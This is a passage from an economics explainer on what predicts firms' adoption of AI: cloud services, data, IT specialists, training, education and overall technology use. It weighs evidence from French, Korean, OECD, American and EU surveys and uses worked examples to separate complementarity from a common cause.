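| Internet of Things | 5.1 (2.2) | 8.9 (2.1) | 2.4 (0.8) |

Firms that already had cloud services were no more likely to start using AI than firms without them. This is weak evidence against the idea that the cloud prepares firms for AI. The linear estimate has a rough 95% interval from −3.7 to 3.9 percentage points, and an increase of 3.9 points would be very large when only 2.7% of firms used AI. The probit estimate is also close to zero, with a narrower interval of about 0.8 points either side, but even 0.8 points is more than half of that year's rise in AI use. One year, rather than the four allowed for in the Italian study, may also be too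 short for a firm to move its records to the cloud, combine them and build something with them.

The Internet of Things result fits the data mechanism better. Sensors have to collect readings for some time before an AI model can learn from them, and firms that already had connected devices in 2017 were about five percentage points more likely to adopt AI. But that estimate also depends on the choice of regression model, and it is not statistically significant in a logit.

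The link between big data and AI is much stronger when firms adopt both in the same year. In the British survey, the large coefficient on big data partly reflected the definition of AI. The Korean survey defined the two separately, so the questionnaire's design is less likely to explain the link. But a firm could still report both because of a single project, such as a retailer's machine learning system for analysing customers' purchases.

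About three quarters of the Korean AI users in 2018 had developed their AI themselves. These firms should have the most use for rented computers, which makes the result for existing cloud services more surprising. Part of the reason may be that this survey, like the European one, also counted firms as cloud users if they rented only applications, such as payroll software.

Firms that buy AI still seem to need other assets. In the probit and logit models, firms with a larger share of intangible assets were more likely to adopt either kind of AI, though the result for bought-in AI was not significant in the linear model. The estimates for cloud services and big data combine both kinds of AI, so they cannot show whether firms that buy AI have less need for cloud services or big data.

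### When the cloud package contains the AI

If a supplier adds an AI assistant to its online office software, a customer may become an AI user without buying anything new. A single subscription then makes the firm both a cloud user and an AI user, as a paid chatbot does. In the OECD's figure for Italian financial firms, most respondents get at least some of their AI through the cloud, so this overlap could be common.

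Suppose that 500 firms pay for cloud services and 500 do not, and that 10% of each group use AI. A supplier then adds an AI assistant to the software of 100 cloud users that had no AI. If staff at all 100 firms start using it and the firms report this, the AI rate among cloud users rises to 30%. The 100 firms did not go through the steps of renting computers, running trials and combining data, even though the higher rate makes it look as if the cloud led them to adopt AI.

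Many firms may not notice or report AI that comes with other software. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024) warn in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* that firms can use AI inside a supplier's system without knowing it. The payments company Ramp reports in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* that the Bureau interviewed respondents and found that some had first answered "no" to the old, narrower question even though they used AI tools included in their software.

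If none of the 100 firms in the example report the assistant as AI, the measured AI rate among cloud users stays at 10%, although 30% of them use AI. Bundling can therefore make the link between cloud and AI look stronger or weaker than it is, depending on what respondents recognise as AI. Researchers can reduce the problem by leaving out the cloud services most likely to contain AI, or by using firms' cloud answers from several years earlier.

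### When a firm buys the cloud for AI

A firm may also decide to use AI first and then buy the cloud services it needs. Bonney and colleagues analysed about 164,500 responses to an American survey from the winter of 2023–24, which asked firms using AI what changes they had made to use it. Buying cloud services or storage was among the most common changes, along with training staff and developing new ways of working.

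This could explain why Korean firms tended to adopt the cloud and AI in the same year, while those that already had the cloud were no more likely to adopt AI. If the furniture maker decides in March to predict breakdowns, rents storage in April and has a working model by October, an annual survey will show that it adopted both technologies in the same year. The survey would show the same thing if the firm had rented the storage for its accounts and only later thought of the model.

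In the first case, the cloud may still be a complement, because the firm bought it to make AI more valuable. But the purchase did not give the firm the idea of using AI. Cheaper cloud services would help firms whose AI plans are held back by cost, and would do less for firms that see no use for AI. A regression that treats every cloud purchase as coming before the decision to use AI will therefore overstate how many firms would adopt AI if a government paid for their cloud services.

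## IT specialists, training and education

Even with cheap computing power and good records, a firm needs somebody to notice what AI could do for it. At the furniture maker, one of the two IT specialists might realise that the cutting machines' vibration readings could help predict breakdowns. *Le taux d'usage de l'intelligence artificielle multiplié par trois*, a bulletin from the French statistical office Insee, reports that 71% of French firms without AI said in 2025 that they saw no use for it. Some were probably right, but others may have had no staff who could identify a use.

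### What IT staff do

Once the furniture maker has an idea, its specialists can compare building a model with buying one. Suppose a model takes €35,000 of staff time to build and €5,000 a year to maintain, while the machine manufacturer's warning service costs €12,000 a year. Building the model saves €7,000 a year, which recovers the initial outlay in five years. A firm without specialists would struggle to make this estimate and could not build the model.

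In both cases, someone has to connect the AI to the firm's existing systems, so that the machines send their readings to the model and each warning reaches the mechanics' work schedule. If the firm later switches to a harder wood, its machines will vibrate more, and the model may give false alarms until someone retrains it. If the furniture maker subscribed to the manufacturer's AI, the manufacturer would retrain it, but the furniture maker would still have to make the connections. IT staff should therefore matter for both kinds of AI, but more for AI that a firm builds.

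### Five measures of skill

Studies of AI adoption use at least five variables to measure skills, often under the single heading of "human capital":

- whether the firm employs any IT specialist
- the share of its staff who are IT specialists
- whether it trains its IT specialists
- whether it trains other employees in IT
- the share of its staff with a degree

These measures can differ a lot within one firm. Two specialists make up 3.3% of the furniture maker's staff, but they would be 0.03% of a supermarket chain's 6,000 employees. A law firm might have a staff that is 80% graduates and no IT specialists.

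The two shares come from linked registers, in which statisticians match a firm's survey answers to official records of its employees' jobs or education.

### IT engineers in French firms

Fontanelli, Calvino and colleagues (2025), in *Human after all*, used such records for a sample of about 9,000 French firms with at least ten employees. The survey asked about AI use in 2018, before generative AI, and 11% of firms said they used it. Fontanelli and colleagues divided skilled jobs into six groups, including IT engineers, IT technicians and engineers in other fields. On average, IT engineers made up 6.0% of staff at firms that used AI and 1.5% at other firms. The difference was much smaller for IT technicians, who made up 1.6% and 0.9%.

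A probit model adjusted for firms' sales, age, industry, region, capital, exports and use of other digital tools. Each extra percentage point in the share of IT engineers was associated with a 0.17-point higher probability of using AI. None of the other five groups had a clear link with AI use.

Firms may also hire IT engineers because they have adopted AI, which would produce the same result. To address this, Fontanelli and colleagues used instrumental variables. They predicted each firm's 2018 staff shares from its shares in 2011, when hardly any French firms can have used AI, and then related AI use to the predicted shares instead of the actual ones. Engineers hired for an AI project in 2017, for example, would not count towards a firm's predicted share. The estimate barely changed, at 0.15 points, with a rough 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.26.

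The method makes it unlikely that AI adoption explains the link, but it can't rule out a common cause, such as an owner who is keen on technology, whose enthusiasm would affect the 2011 shares as much as the 2018 shares. The firms that used AI in 2018 already had a share of IT engineers about three percentage points higher in 2010 than other firms in their industries, and the gap did not clearly widen before 2018. This is further evidence that firms did not hire engineers in preparation for AI, but a lasting difference between firms would produce the same pattern.

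The result is clear for services but not for manufacturing. The manufacturing estimate is 0.18 points, about the same as in services, but its standard error is 0.48, so the estimate is too imprecise to show whether IT engineers matter there. Few manufacturers employ any IT engineers, who made up only 0.5% of the staff at manufacturers with AI and 0.3% at those without.

The type of IT work also seems to matter. In *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, an OECD study of 15 countries, Calvino, Costa and Haerle (2026) cite an earlier version of the French research, which found that the link with AI adoption came mainly from IT engineers in research and development. These engineers design new systems, whereas many technicians keep existing ones running. But firms with research departments may be more likely to try AI whatever their engineers do.

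### How much difference the engineers make

Fontanelli and colleagues calculated that the average probability of adopting AI would rise from 10.1% to 10.6% if every firm without AI raised its share of IT engineers to the average for AI users in its sector. French firms of this size employed about 397,000 IT engineers, and the increase would require about 216,000 more. France trains around 5,500 a year, so training that many would take almost 40 years.

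In IT services, the probability would rise by 7.4 points, because the average share of engineers would rise from 29% to 48%. In other services, it would rise by about half a point. The 2024 version, *The role of human capital for AI adoption*, put the overall gain at 0.81 points and the number of engineers needed at about 450,000, so these figures depend heavily on how they are calculated.

Fontanelli and colleagues conclude that shortages of advanced digital skills clearly held back AI. A gain of half a point is hard to reconcile with that conclusion, at least outside the IT industry. They argue that the gain is small because few firms had adopted AI by 2018, and that it should grow as AI spreads. This is possible, and the link has at least lasted. In Insee's 2025 data, 18% of firms used AI. Firms where engineers and technical managers had made up more than 15% of the staff were 1.8 times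 as likely to use it as other firms of similar size and industry. But that group includes engineers outside IT, so the two results are not directly comparable.

### Buying AI and building it

The French survey also recorded whether firms bought their AI or developed it themselves. Calvino and Fontanelli (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, complementary assets and productivity*, used the survey's yes/no questions on specialists and training, while Fontanelli and colleagues used the share of IT engineers. The table gives the estimated percentage-point difference in the probability of buying or developing AI, with standard errors in brackets.

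| Skill variable | Buying AI | Building AI |
|---|---|---|
| Employs any IT specialist | 0.6 (1.2) | 2.8 (0.6) |
| Trains other employees in IT | 1.9 (1.1) | 0.3 (0.5) |
| One more percentage point of IT engineers | 0.09 (0.04) | 0.07 (0.02) |

Firms that employ an IT specialist are more likely to build AI, but no more likely to buy it. The 2.8-percentage-point difference is large, given that only 3.2% of firms built AI, compared with 9.9% that bought it. The pattern fits the idea that a supplier's staff do much of the work when a firm buys AI.

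The share of IT engineers, however, predicts both building and buying AI. Raising that share from zero to 5% would add only about half a percentage point to the probability of buying AI. This is compatible with the estimate for employing any specialist, which is too imprecise to exclude such a small effect and also counts firms whose only specialist is a technician. Engineers still seem to matter more for building, since an extra percentage point in their share raises the probability of building AI by about 2.5% and of buying it by about 1%, relative to how common each is.

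Firms with more engineers outside IT were more likely to build AI and less likely to buy it. Their engineers may have been able to write the software, which could also help explain why about 41% of the surveyed firms that said they had developed AI in-house also said they had no IT specialists. Some of these firms may instead have misunderstood one of the questions.

In early 2020, large and technical firms did most of the in-house AI development across Europe, according to a 30-country survey listed in *From the firm- to the application-level*.

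### Graduates and technical staff in three countries

In the OECD study, firms with a larger share of graduates were more likely to use AI in the three countries where surveys could be matched to employee records. Each additional percentage point of staff with a university degree or similar qualification was associated with a higher probability of AI adoption, by 0.53 percentage points in Denmark, 0.24 in the Netherlands and 0.15 in Portugal. A Danish firm with 30% graduates would therefore be about 11 percentage points more likely to use AI than one of the same size, age and industry with 10%. In Portugal, the difference would be three points.

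Results for technical jobs are mixed. A higher share of engineers and technicians was associated with more AI use in Portugal. In Denmark, it was associated with more big data analysis and 3D printing, but had no clear link with AI. The French results suggest a possible reason, since IT engineers were the only technical group there with a clear link to AI. A variable that combines them with laboratory technicians and civil engineers could easily hide that link.

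The consistent link between education and AI use is harder to explain. In France, the share of managers and other non-technical professionals, many of whom presumably have degrees, had no clear link with AI use in a model that controlled for the share of IT engineers. The OECD's education estimates do not control for that share, so they may partly reflect IT engineers with degrees. Calvino and colleagues report that the link between education and AI use remained significant after they adjusted for firms' use of other digital technologies, but they do not report how much it shrank.

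Graduates also tend to do more of the work that AI can help with, such as writing reports and analysing figures. A firm with many graduates may therefore have more uses for AI, even if their education does not make AI easier to adopt. In that case, sending the furniture maker's machine operators to university would not help it use AI to predict breakdowns.

### Why training can predict AI use when employing specialists does not

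In the British survey, Hainsworth found that training IT specialists added 6.4 percentage points to the probability of AI use, while employing them added only 1.3. In the OECD study, however, employing specialists clearly predicted AI use in five of the six countries with data, while training other staff did so in only two of five.

One possible explanation is that nearly all large firms have specialists, so having them doesn't distinguish large firms that use AI from those that don't. This could be a problem in a sample of large firms, but most samples include many small ones, which are less likely to have specialists. INE, Spain's statistical office, reports that employees did IT work in 82% of firms with at least 250 staff, 57% of medium-sized firms and 32% of small ones. In France, only 17% of firms had an IT specialist in 2018. Specialists also seem to be more than a sign of firm size,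 because their link with AI use remained after Calvino and Fontanelli added skills and digital technologies to their model. The gap in AI use between the largest and smallest firms fell from 7.1 points to 1.1, while employing specialists was still associated with 3.3 points more AI use.

Outsourcing is a better explanation, because firms that leave their IT to contractors can still adopt AI. If enough of them did, the gap in AI use between firms with and without their own specialists would narrow. In Spain, outside providers did IT work for 75% of small firms and 79% of large ones. At least 43% of small firms must therefore have relied on outside providers alone, while at least 61% of large firms used both providers and their own employees.

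The French results on buying and building AI support this too, because specialists made a clear difference only in firms that built their own. Most firms don't build it, and Insee reports that 80% of French firms with AI in 2025 had bought ready-made software. Outsourcing could therefore explain why employing specialists is a weak predictor of AI adoption in Britain, where two thirds of the firms counted as AI users had an outside business analyse their data. It does not explain why training predicts adoption so strongly.

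Training may instead follow the decision to adopt. In the American survey described earlier, training staff was among the most common changes firms made to use AI. But this cannot be the whole explanation. Lo Turco and Sterlacchini (2026), in *Factors enhancing AI adoption by firms. Evidence from France*, followed firms that answered the French survey twice. Those that trained employees in IT in 2018 were more likely to start using AI in 2020. A few may have trained staff for a project they had already planned, but two years is a long time to prepare for ready-made software. In a 2024 version of the study, they also found that firms that trained or recruited staff for IT were more likely to keep using AI once they had it.

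If firms mostly trained staff after adopting AI, training might be more strongly linked with buying AI than with building it, because employees must learn to use a product that somebody else designed. The estimate in the table is larger for buying (1.9 points) than for building (0.3 points), but neither is clearly different from zero. The same pattern would appear if firms trained staff before buying AI.

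The British result may have a simpler explanation. Hainsworth's variable covers training for IT specialists, whereas the French and OECD variables cover training for other employees. A firm that trains its IT specialists probably has a larger or more ambitious IT department than a firm with a single technician. Both firms would report employing specialists, so the training variable may pick up the difference between them. Ordinary IT staff may also know little about AI. Among large French firms without AI in 2025, 73% cited a lack of expertise, although most firms of that size probably had IT staff. If training mainly reflects the kind of IT department a firm has, training a lone technician would increase AI adoption by much less than 6.4 points.

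## Which digital technologies firms adopt together, and in what order

A firm with an ambitious IT department usually uses several technologies at once, so cloud services may predict AI use only because firms tend to use them alongside other technologies. To see how AI fits in with the others, researchers have to ask the same firms about many technologies. The broadest such comparison is *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, the OECD study that linked AI use to education and IT staff.

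### One program in 15 countries

Firms' survey answers are confidential, so Calvino, Costa and Haerle could not pool the national data. Instead, the OECD wrote a single statistical program, which experts in each country ran on their own surveys, sending back only the results. An earlier OECD study of 11 countries used the same method and found that AI use was associated with the use of other digital technologies, as reported on VoxEU, a website for economic research.

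The calculations are therefore the same for every country, but the survey questions differ. The Japanese survey's AI question covered only machine learning, while the German survey defined AI as a method that lets computers solve problems on their own. The Korean survey also leaves out many firms with fewer than 50 employees. The data run from 2017 to 2023, so they mostly describe firms before generative AI became common.

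### Why cloud services and business software are central

Calvino and colleagues first counted how many firms used each pair of technologies and drew the counts as a network. Each technology is a point, and the line between two points is thicker when more firms use both.

They then gave each technology a score called eigenvector centrality, which is high if the technology shares many users with other high-scoring technologies. For technology i, the score is

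cᵢ = (nᵢ₁c₁ + nᵢ₂c₂ + … + nᵢₖcₖ) ÷ λ

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of firms that use both i and j, and λ is a scaling constant. Each score depends on all the others, so a computer starts with equal scores and recalculates them until they stop changing.

Calvino and colleagues used 23 surveys from 12 countries to map networks of technologies that firms adopt together. Cloud services, fast broadband and two kinds of business software were usually at the centre. One is customer relationship management software, which records a firm's dealings with its customers. The other is enterprise resource planning software, which lets departments such as accounting and production share one set of records. In the Swiss network for 2019, cloud services and both kinds of software were grouped with the Internet of Things, while AI belonged to a separate group of more advanced technologies.

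These technologies could plausibly help a firm use AI. To forecast demand, for example, the furniture maker could use past enquiries and sales from its customer software, and stock levels and production times from its planning software. Cloud services would make these records easier to combine. Calvino and colleagues make a similar argument and call such technologies "enablers".

But a technology that most firms have will be central for that reason alone. Suppose that, out of 1,000 firms, 600 use cloud services, 500 use planning software, 400 use customer software and 50 use AI, and that using one technology makes a firm no more likely to use another. About 300 firms would still use both cloud services and planning software, while only about 30 would use both cloud services and AI. The centrality scores, scaled so that the highest is 1, would be 1 for cloud services, 0.96 for planning software,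 0.87 for customer software and 0.14 for AI. The network would look much like the real ones, although no technology in it enables any other.

A fairer measure divides the number of firms that use both technologies by the number one would expect from chance:

ratio = (firms using both × all firms) ÷ (users of the first × users of the second)

In the example, the ratio for cloud services and AI is (30 × 1,000) ÷ (600 × 50) = 1, so there is no link. If 45 of the 50 AI users had cloud services, the ratio would be 1.5.

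The OECD's results by industry also suggest that centrality partly measures how common a technology is. AI is more central in the IT industry than in the economy as a whole, and 3D printing is more central in manufacturing. In almost every country, AI is most common in the IT industry and 3D printing is most common in manufacturing.

Fast broadband is central in the networks, and in most of the countries more than 60% of firms have it. But when Calvino and colleagues compared otherwise similar firms, they found a clear link between fast broadband and AI use in only one of the four countries with data, Estonia. Slow connections may well hold some firms back, but a fast connection is a weak predictor of whether a firm uses AI.

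### Technology intensity and AI use

Adoption regressions compare similar firms, and they are more informative than the networks because they include firms that use neither technology. Calvino and colleagues used a linear probability model that included firm size, age, industry and survey year. Firms with at least 250 people were on average 20 percentage points more likely to use AI than otherwise similar small firms, and the gap ranged from 5 to 37 points across countries.

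A second version of the model adds technology intensity, the share of the other surveyed technologies that a firm uses:

technology intensity = other technologies used ÷ other technologies in the survey

The full list has eight technologies: big data analysis, cloud services, the Internet of Things, robots, 3D printing, customer software, planning software and online sales. AI is not on the list because the model is meant to predict it. Most surveys cover only some of the eight. If a survey covers five and the furniture maker uses three of them, its technology intensity is 60%.

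Technology intensity predicted AI use in all ten countries where Calvino and colleagues could measure it. The table shows how much more likely a firm was to use AI for each extra 10 points of technology intensity. It also shows the share of the variation in AI use that the model explained (R-squared) without and with the new variables. A dash means the two models used quite different samples, so their R-squared values are not comparable.

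| Country | Extra AI use per 10 points of technology intensity (percentage points) | R-squared before (%) | R-squared after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 9.0 | – | – |
| Netherlands | 7.5 | 11.5 | 23.6 |
| Belgium | 6.3 | 14.0 | 20.7 |
| Canada | 5.5 | 7.7 | 19.9 |
| France | 5.0 | 9.6 | 14.6 |
| Portugal | 4.2 | 9.2 | 12.9 |
| Italy | 3.1 | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| Switzerland | 1.8 | – | – |
| United Kingdom | 1.7 | 6.1 | 8.3 |
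| Estonia | 1.3 | – | – |

The furniture maker might use three of five other technologies while a similar firm uses one, a gap of 40 percentage points in the share used. The furniture maker would then be about 25 percentage points more likely to use AI if both firms were Belgian, 36 points if they were Danish and five points if they were Estonian.

Chance can't explain such a wide range. The rough 95% interval for 10 points of technology intensity is 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points in Estonia and 7.7 to 10.3 in Denmark. But this doesn't show that digital capital matters seven times as much in Denmark, because the gaps between firms in percentage points tend to be smaller where few firms use AI, and because the surveys cover different technologies. One more technology adds 33 points to a firm's intensity if the list has three items, but only 12.5 if it has eight.

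The gain in R-squared is modest in most countries. Adding technology intensity alone raised it by 2.2 to 6.7 percentage points in Belgium, France, Portugal, Italy and the United Kingdom. The gains in Canada and the Netherlands were about 12 points, but those models also added fast broadband, IT specialists and IT training. None of these three had a clear link with AI use in Canada, so technology intensity probably accounts for most of the gain there. Even in the Netherlands, where the sample shrank by only 23 of about 30,000 firms, the model leaves more than three quarters of the variation unexplained.

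In the British survey that Hainsworth used, the definitions of big data analysis and AI overlapped, which probably inflated the link between them. The OECD results for Belgium, France, Italy and Portugal do not have this problem, because no survey year in those countries covered both AI and big data analysis. The measure of technology intensity in the AI model therefore excluded big data analysis, and it still predicted AI use in all four countries.

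The measure treats every technology alike. A firm with robots and 3D printers can have the same score as one with cloud services and customer software, though the second firm probably has more data that a model could use. A government therefore can't use the coefficient to decide which technology to subsidise.

Technology intensity also predicted the use of 3D printing, in all eight countries with data. Online sales and customer software do little to make a 3D printer more useful, so this link probably arises partly because some kinds of firm are more likely to buy new technology in general, and the same may be true of the link with AI.

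Calvino and colleagues conclude that a firm's "prior" use of digital technologies matters for adopting new ones, but they measured technology intensity in the same year as AI use. A firm that bought cloud services to run AI would therefore raise the coefficient on technology intensity as much as one that had used the cloud for a decade.

### IT staff in firms with the same technologies

The second version of the model also includes IT specialists and IT training for other employees where the surveys covered them. The table gives the difference in the probability of using AI, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

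| Country | Employs IT specialists | Trains other employees in IT |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 13.3 (2.4) | 0.0 (2.1) |
| Estonia | 9.4 (2.9) | 10.7 (2.5) |
| Germany | 5.6 (2.0) | 3.3 (0.9) |
| Israel | 5.5 (2.1) | 4.5 (4.0) |
| Netherlands | 5.0 (0.7) | 5.8 (0.7) |
| Switzerland | 4.7 (1.9) | – |
| Canada | 0.2 (2.0) | 1.3 (2.4) |

For every country here except Germany and Israel, the model also controls for technology intensity, the share of the other technologies that a firm uses. Among similar Danish firms with the same technology intensity, those with IT specialists were 13 percentage points more likely to use AI than those without. This suggests that having specialists doesn't only reflect how much technology a firm uses, though it could still reflect something else, such as how complicated the firm's systems are.

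IT specialists were statistically significantly linked to AI use in six of seven countries, and training was in three of six. The study's summary gives five of six for specialists and two of five for training, and it counts nine countries for technology intensity instead of ten. Leaving out Estonia gives all three of the summary's figures, so Calvino and colleagues may have added the Estonian results after writing it. The difference matters most for training, where Estonia has the largest estimate.

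### The American evidence on order

*Advanced Technologies Adoption and Use by U.S. Firms* (Zolas, Kroff and colleagues, 2020) suggests that firms adopt digital technologies in a typical order. It analyses a Census Bureau survey that went to about 850,000 firms in 2018. The law required firms to reply, and 68.7% did. The survey covered whether firms kept information such as payroll and accounts in digital form, bought cloud services, or used any of several "advanced business technologies". These technologies included machine learning and voice recognition, but also robots and touchscreens.

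Zolas and colleagues estimate that 90.2% of firms kept at least one type of information digitally, 78.4% bought at least one cloud service and 10.3% used at least one advanced technology. Most firms with an advanced technology also had digital information and cloud services. Zolas and colleagues describe this as a hierarchy, in which firms may digitise their records first, then move to the cloud and then adopt technologies such as AI.

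The three percentages include estimates for firms that skipped a question or didn't know the answer. Without these estimates, the rates are 75.6%, 54.1% and 8.5%. Zolas and colleagues estimated missing answers about cloud services from each firm's answers about digital information, and missing answers about advanced technologies from its answers about both digital information and cloud services. The estimates therefore repeat the pattern among firms that did reply and add no new evidence for a hierarchy.

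As in the networks, common technologies often appear together even when they are unrelated. If 90.2% of firms have digital information and 78.4% have cloud services, about 71% would have both by chance (0.902 × 0.784 = 0.707). Most users of any unrelated third technology would then have both as well, so the finding that most AI users have both is what we would expect from chance.

*AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023) provides a better test with the same survey. It counts a firm as an AI user if the firm used machine learning, machine vision, language processing, voice recognition or automated guided vehicles to produce goods or services, and 5.8% of firms did. Among firms of similar size and age in the same state and narrowly defined industry, those that bought cloud services were five percentage points more likely to use AI than those that did not, and those with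 digital information were two points more likely than those without it.

A five-point difference is large when only 5.8% of all firms use AI, so how common the cloud is does not fully explain its link with AI in America. McElheran and colleagues found that AI users were most likely to be firms that analysed their data in the cloud, which fits the idea that AI needs accessible data. These firms were also the most likely to store production records digitally.

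The comparison still cannot show the order of adoption, because McElheran and colleagues had only one year of data. Among firms with robots, 57.5% also used AI, about ten times the rate for all firms. But only 1.3% of firms had robots, so only around one in eight AI users can have had them. Most firms that adopted AI did so without robots, so the strong link does not show that robots usually come first. Part of the link may also come from the definition of AI, which includes guided warehouse vehicles that do much the same work as mobile robots.

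### What European industries had before AI

One way to establish the order is to measure digital capital before AI use. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, did this for 24 industries in 15 EU countries. For each industry in each country, such as hotels in Portugal, they tried to explain the share of firms that used AI between 2021 and 2025. They looked separately at firms that used at least three AI technologies.

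The researchers measured three kinds of capability from before 2021. The first was an index of IT skills based on four variables, including the share of firms that trained staff in IT and the share that employed IT specialists. They combined these variables using principal component analysis, which weights them so that the index captures as much of their variation as possible. The second was organisational capital, or investment in how firms are managed and run. The third was an index of digital access, which covered internet speed and whether firms had a website.

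The model removes average differences between countries, industries and years. For example, Portuguese hotels would count as strong in IT skills only if they did better than expected from Portuguese industries in general and European hotels in general. The model also adjusts for average firm size, IT equipment and several government policies.

Cette and colleagues found that industries with more organisational capital and more IT training before 2021 used AI more afterwards. The relationship was stronger when they counted only firms with at least three AI technologies. This makes sense if a firm can start using a single product, such as a chatbot, with little preparation but needs skilled staff to run several systems. Cette and colleagues do not highlight digital access as a driver, which fits the OECD study's weak results for fast broadband.

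The skills came first, so AI adopted after 2021 cannot have caused them. But a lasting difference between industries, such as better managers, could have caused both the skills and the AI adoption. Industry averages also cannot show whether the firms that trained their staff were the ones that later used AI.

Cette and colleagues also examined the obstacles to AI that firms named, grouping lack of data, lack of expertise, incompatible systems and seeing no use for AI as "mismatch" obstacles. Industries where more firms named these obstacles used less AI. This link strengthened between 2021 and 2025, while the links with cost and with legal or privacy worries weakened. Data and skills could now be holding firms back more than cost does, but the mismatch group combines a shortage of digital capital with a lack of interest, and industries where many firms see no use for AI will have fewer users.

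These answers also come from the same years as the figures on AI use. Cette and colleagues point out that using AI could influence the answers, because a firm may discover that it lacks expertise only after it starts.

### Why a usual order does not prove a requirement

Even if better data confirmed the American sequence, with nearly every firm that used AI having first digitised its records and then moved to the cloud, this would not prove that firms need the cloud to use AI, or that moving more firms to the cloud would increase AI adoption. Most people learn to ride a bicycle before they learn to drive, but we would not expect giving every teenager a bicycle to increase the number of drivers.

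Firms tend to adopt digital technologies in a similar order partly because the technologies came on the market at different times. Firms could rent cloud services long before they could buy most of today's AI products. If every firm bought each product soon after it appeared, they would all have adopted the cloud first, even if AI worked equally well without it.

Another reason is that some technologies are useful to more firms. Almost any business can use online accounting software, while a program that predicts machine breakdowns is useful only to firms with machines. A firm that starts with the largest and safest gain will usually buy the accounting software first. The order then reflects how much each product is worth to the firm by itself, even if adopting one does not make the next easier to adopt.

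Whether a step is necessary depends partly on how the technology works. The furniture maker's breakdown model needs digital records, but it can run on the firm's own server instead of in the cloud. A survey would list both digital records and cloud services as earlier steps, although only the records are necessary.

Firms that use AI without the cloud provide better evidence of whether AI requires the cloud than firms that adopt both in the usual order. If AI required the cloud, there would be almost no such firms, or they would soon give up AI. If the cloud only helped, they would exist but be less common than chance predicts. Suppose that 780 of 1,000 firms use the cloud and 60 use AI. If the two were unrelated, about 13 firms would use AI without the cloud. Finding none would suggest that AI requires the cloud, finding five would suggest that the cloud helps or that both have a common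 cause, and finding 13 would suggest that the cloud makes no difference.

Researchers can also follow the same firms over time and compare how many cloud users and non-users start using AI. The Korean study by Cho and colleagues did this over one year and found no clear difference, but its estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. The Census Bureau planned to repeat its questions every three years and expected many of the same firms to answer again. With those answers, researchers could count how many American firms adopted cloud services before AI and how many adopted AI first.

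## Complement or common cause: two explanations and how to tell them apart

Even if firms usually adopt the cloud before AI, the reason could be either complementarity or digital maturity. If a firm started using the cloud for a reason unrelated to its maturity, such as a price cut, it would become more likely to adopt AI only if cloud and AI are complements.

### Complementarity as a property of profits

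Suppose the furniture maker could work out its yearly profit with and without each technology, after paying for them:

| Yearly profit (€ thousand) | No cloud services | Cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 500 | 495 |
| AI | 488 | 498 |

Let P(AI, cloud) be the profit, with 1 for a technology the firm uses and 0 for one it doesn't. AI and cloud services are complements if

P(1,1) − P(1,0) − P(0,1) + P(0,0) > 0

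Here the sum is 498 − 488 − 495 + 500 = 15. Cloud services reduce profit by €5,000 if the firm has no AI but increase it by €10,000 if it does, a difference of €15,000. AI reduces profit by €12,000 without cloud services and increases it by €3,000 with them, which is also a difference of €15,000. The two differences are always equal, so if cloud services make AI more valuable, AI makes cloud services more valuable by the same amount.

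Complements are not always worth buying. Each technology makes the other more valuable to the furniture maker, but the firm earns most with neither, so it would adopt neither.

In *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing*, Milgrom and Roberts (1990) used this kind of reasoning to explain why manufacturers were changing their technology and organisation together. Their method does not require inputs that a firm can vary smoothly, so it also works for yes/no choices such as whether to use AI.

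Textbooks instead usually call two products complements if demand for one falls when the price of the other rises. *Valuing New Goods in a Model with Complementarities* (Gentzkow, 2006) shows that the two definitions agree in a simple model with two products. With three or more, they can differ. Suppose the cloud makes data analysis cheaper and data analysis makes AI more accurate, but the cloud does nothing for AI directly. If the firm's data analysis stays the same, the sum above is zero. But if the cloud gets cheaper, the firm will probably analyse more data and then have more reason to use AI. A government that wants to know how cheaper cloud services would affect AI adoption needs this combined effect.

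### How a common cause produces the same pattern

In the rival explanation, digital maturity, m, makes a firm more likely to use both the cloud and AI. A simple version is

AI = a + b × cloud + d × m + e

Here b is the true effect of cloud use on the probability of using AI, d is the effect of maturity, and e is everything else, which we assume is unrelated to cloud use and maturity. Surveys don't record m. If a researcher regresses AI use on cloud use alone, least squares gives cov(AI, cloud) ÷ var(cloud), where the covariance measures how far two variables rise and fall together and the variance measures how much one variable varies. Putting the equation for AI into this formula gives

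estimated effect = b + d × cov(m, cloud) ÷ var(cloud)

The second term is the bias. It is zero if maturity has no effect on AI use or if mature firms are no more likely than others to use the cloud. Otherwise, surveying more firms does not remove it.

For example, suppose half of 1,000 firms are mature. Of the mature firms, 80% use the cloud and 30% use AI. Of the others, 20% use the cloud and 5% use AI. Within each group, firms that use the cloud and firms that don't are equally likely to use AI, so the cloud has no effect.

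| Type of firm | Number of firms | AI users |
|---|---|---|
| Mature, uses the cloud | 400 | 120 |
| Mature, no cloud | 100 | 30 |
| Not mature, uses the cloud | 100 | 5 |
| Not mature, no cloud | 400 | 20 |

Altogether, 125 of the 500 cloud users have AI (25%), compared with 50 of the 500 other firms (10%), a gap of 15 percentage points. The formula gives the same gap. The effect of maturity, d, is 0.25. Maturity and cloud use are both yes/no variables, so their covariance is the share of firms with both minus the product of the separate shares, or 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. The variance of cloud use is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The bias is therefore 0.25 × 0.15 ÷ 0.25 = 0.15.

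If researchers could observe maturity, they could compare equally mature firms, and the gap would disappear. In practice, they have only an imperfect score, such as the number of other technologies a firm uses. Suppose the score classifies 80% of firms correctly and its errors are random. Among firms with a high score, 28.5% of cloud users use AI, compared with 17.5% of other firms. Among firms with a low score, the rates are 17.5% and 6.5%. The gap is 11 points in both groups, so controlling for the score removes only four of the original 15 points.

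The control does so little because each score group still mixes mature firms with less mature ones. Of the 340 high-scoring cloud users, 320 are mature, compared with only 80 of the 160 high-scoring firms without the cloud. Even a score that was right 90% of the time would leave a gap of seven points. With 1,000 firms, the 11-point gap would also look convincing, since its 95% interval is roughly 6 to 16 points. Surveying more firms would narrow the interval but not remove the bias.

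Technology intensity, from the OECD study, is a score of this kind, so it may be too imperfect to rule out maturity as the reason Danish firms with IT specialists use AI more often.

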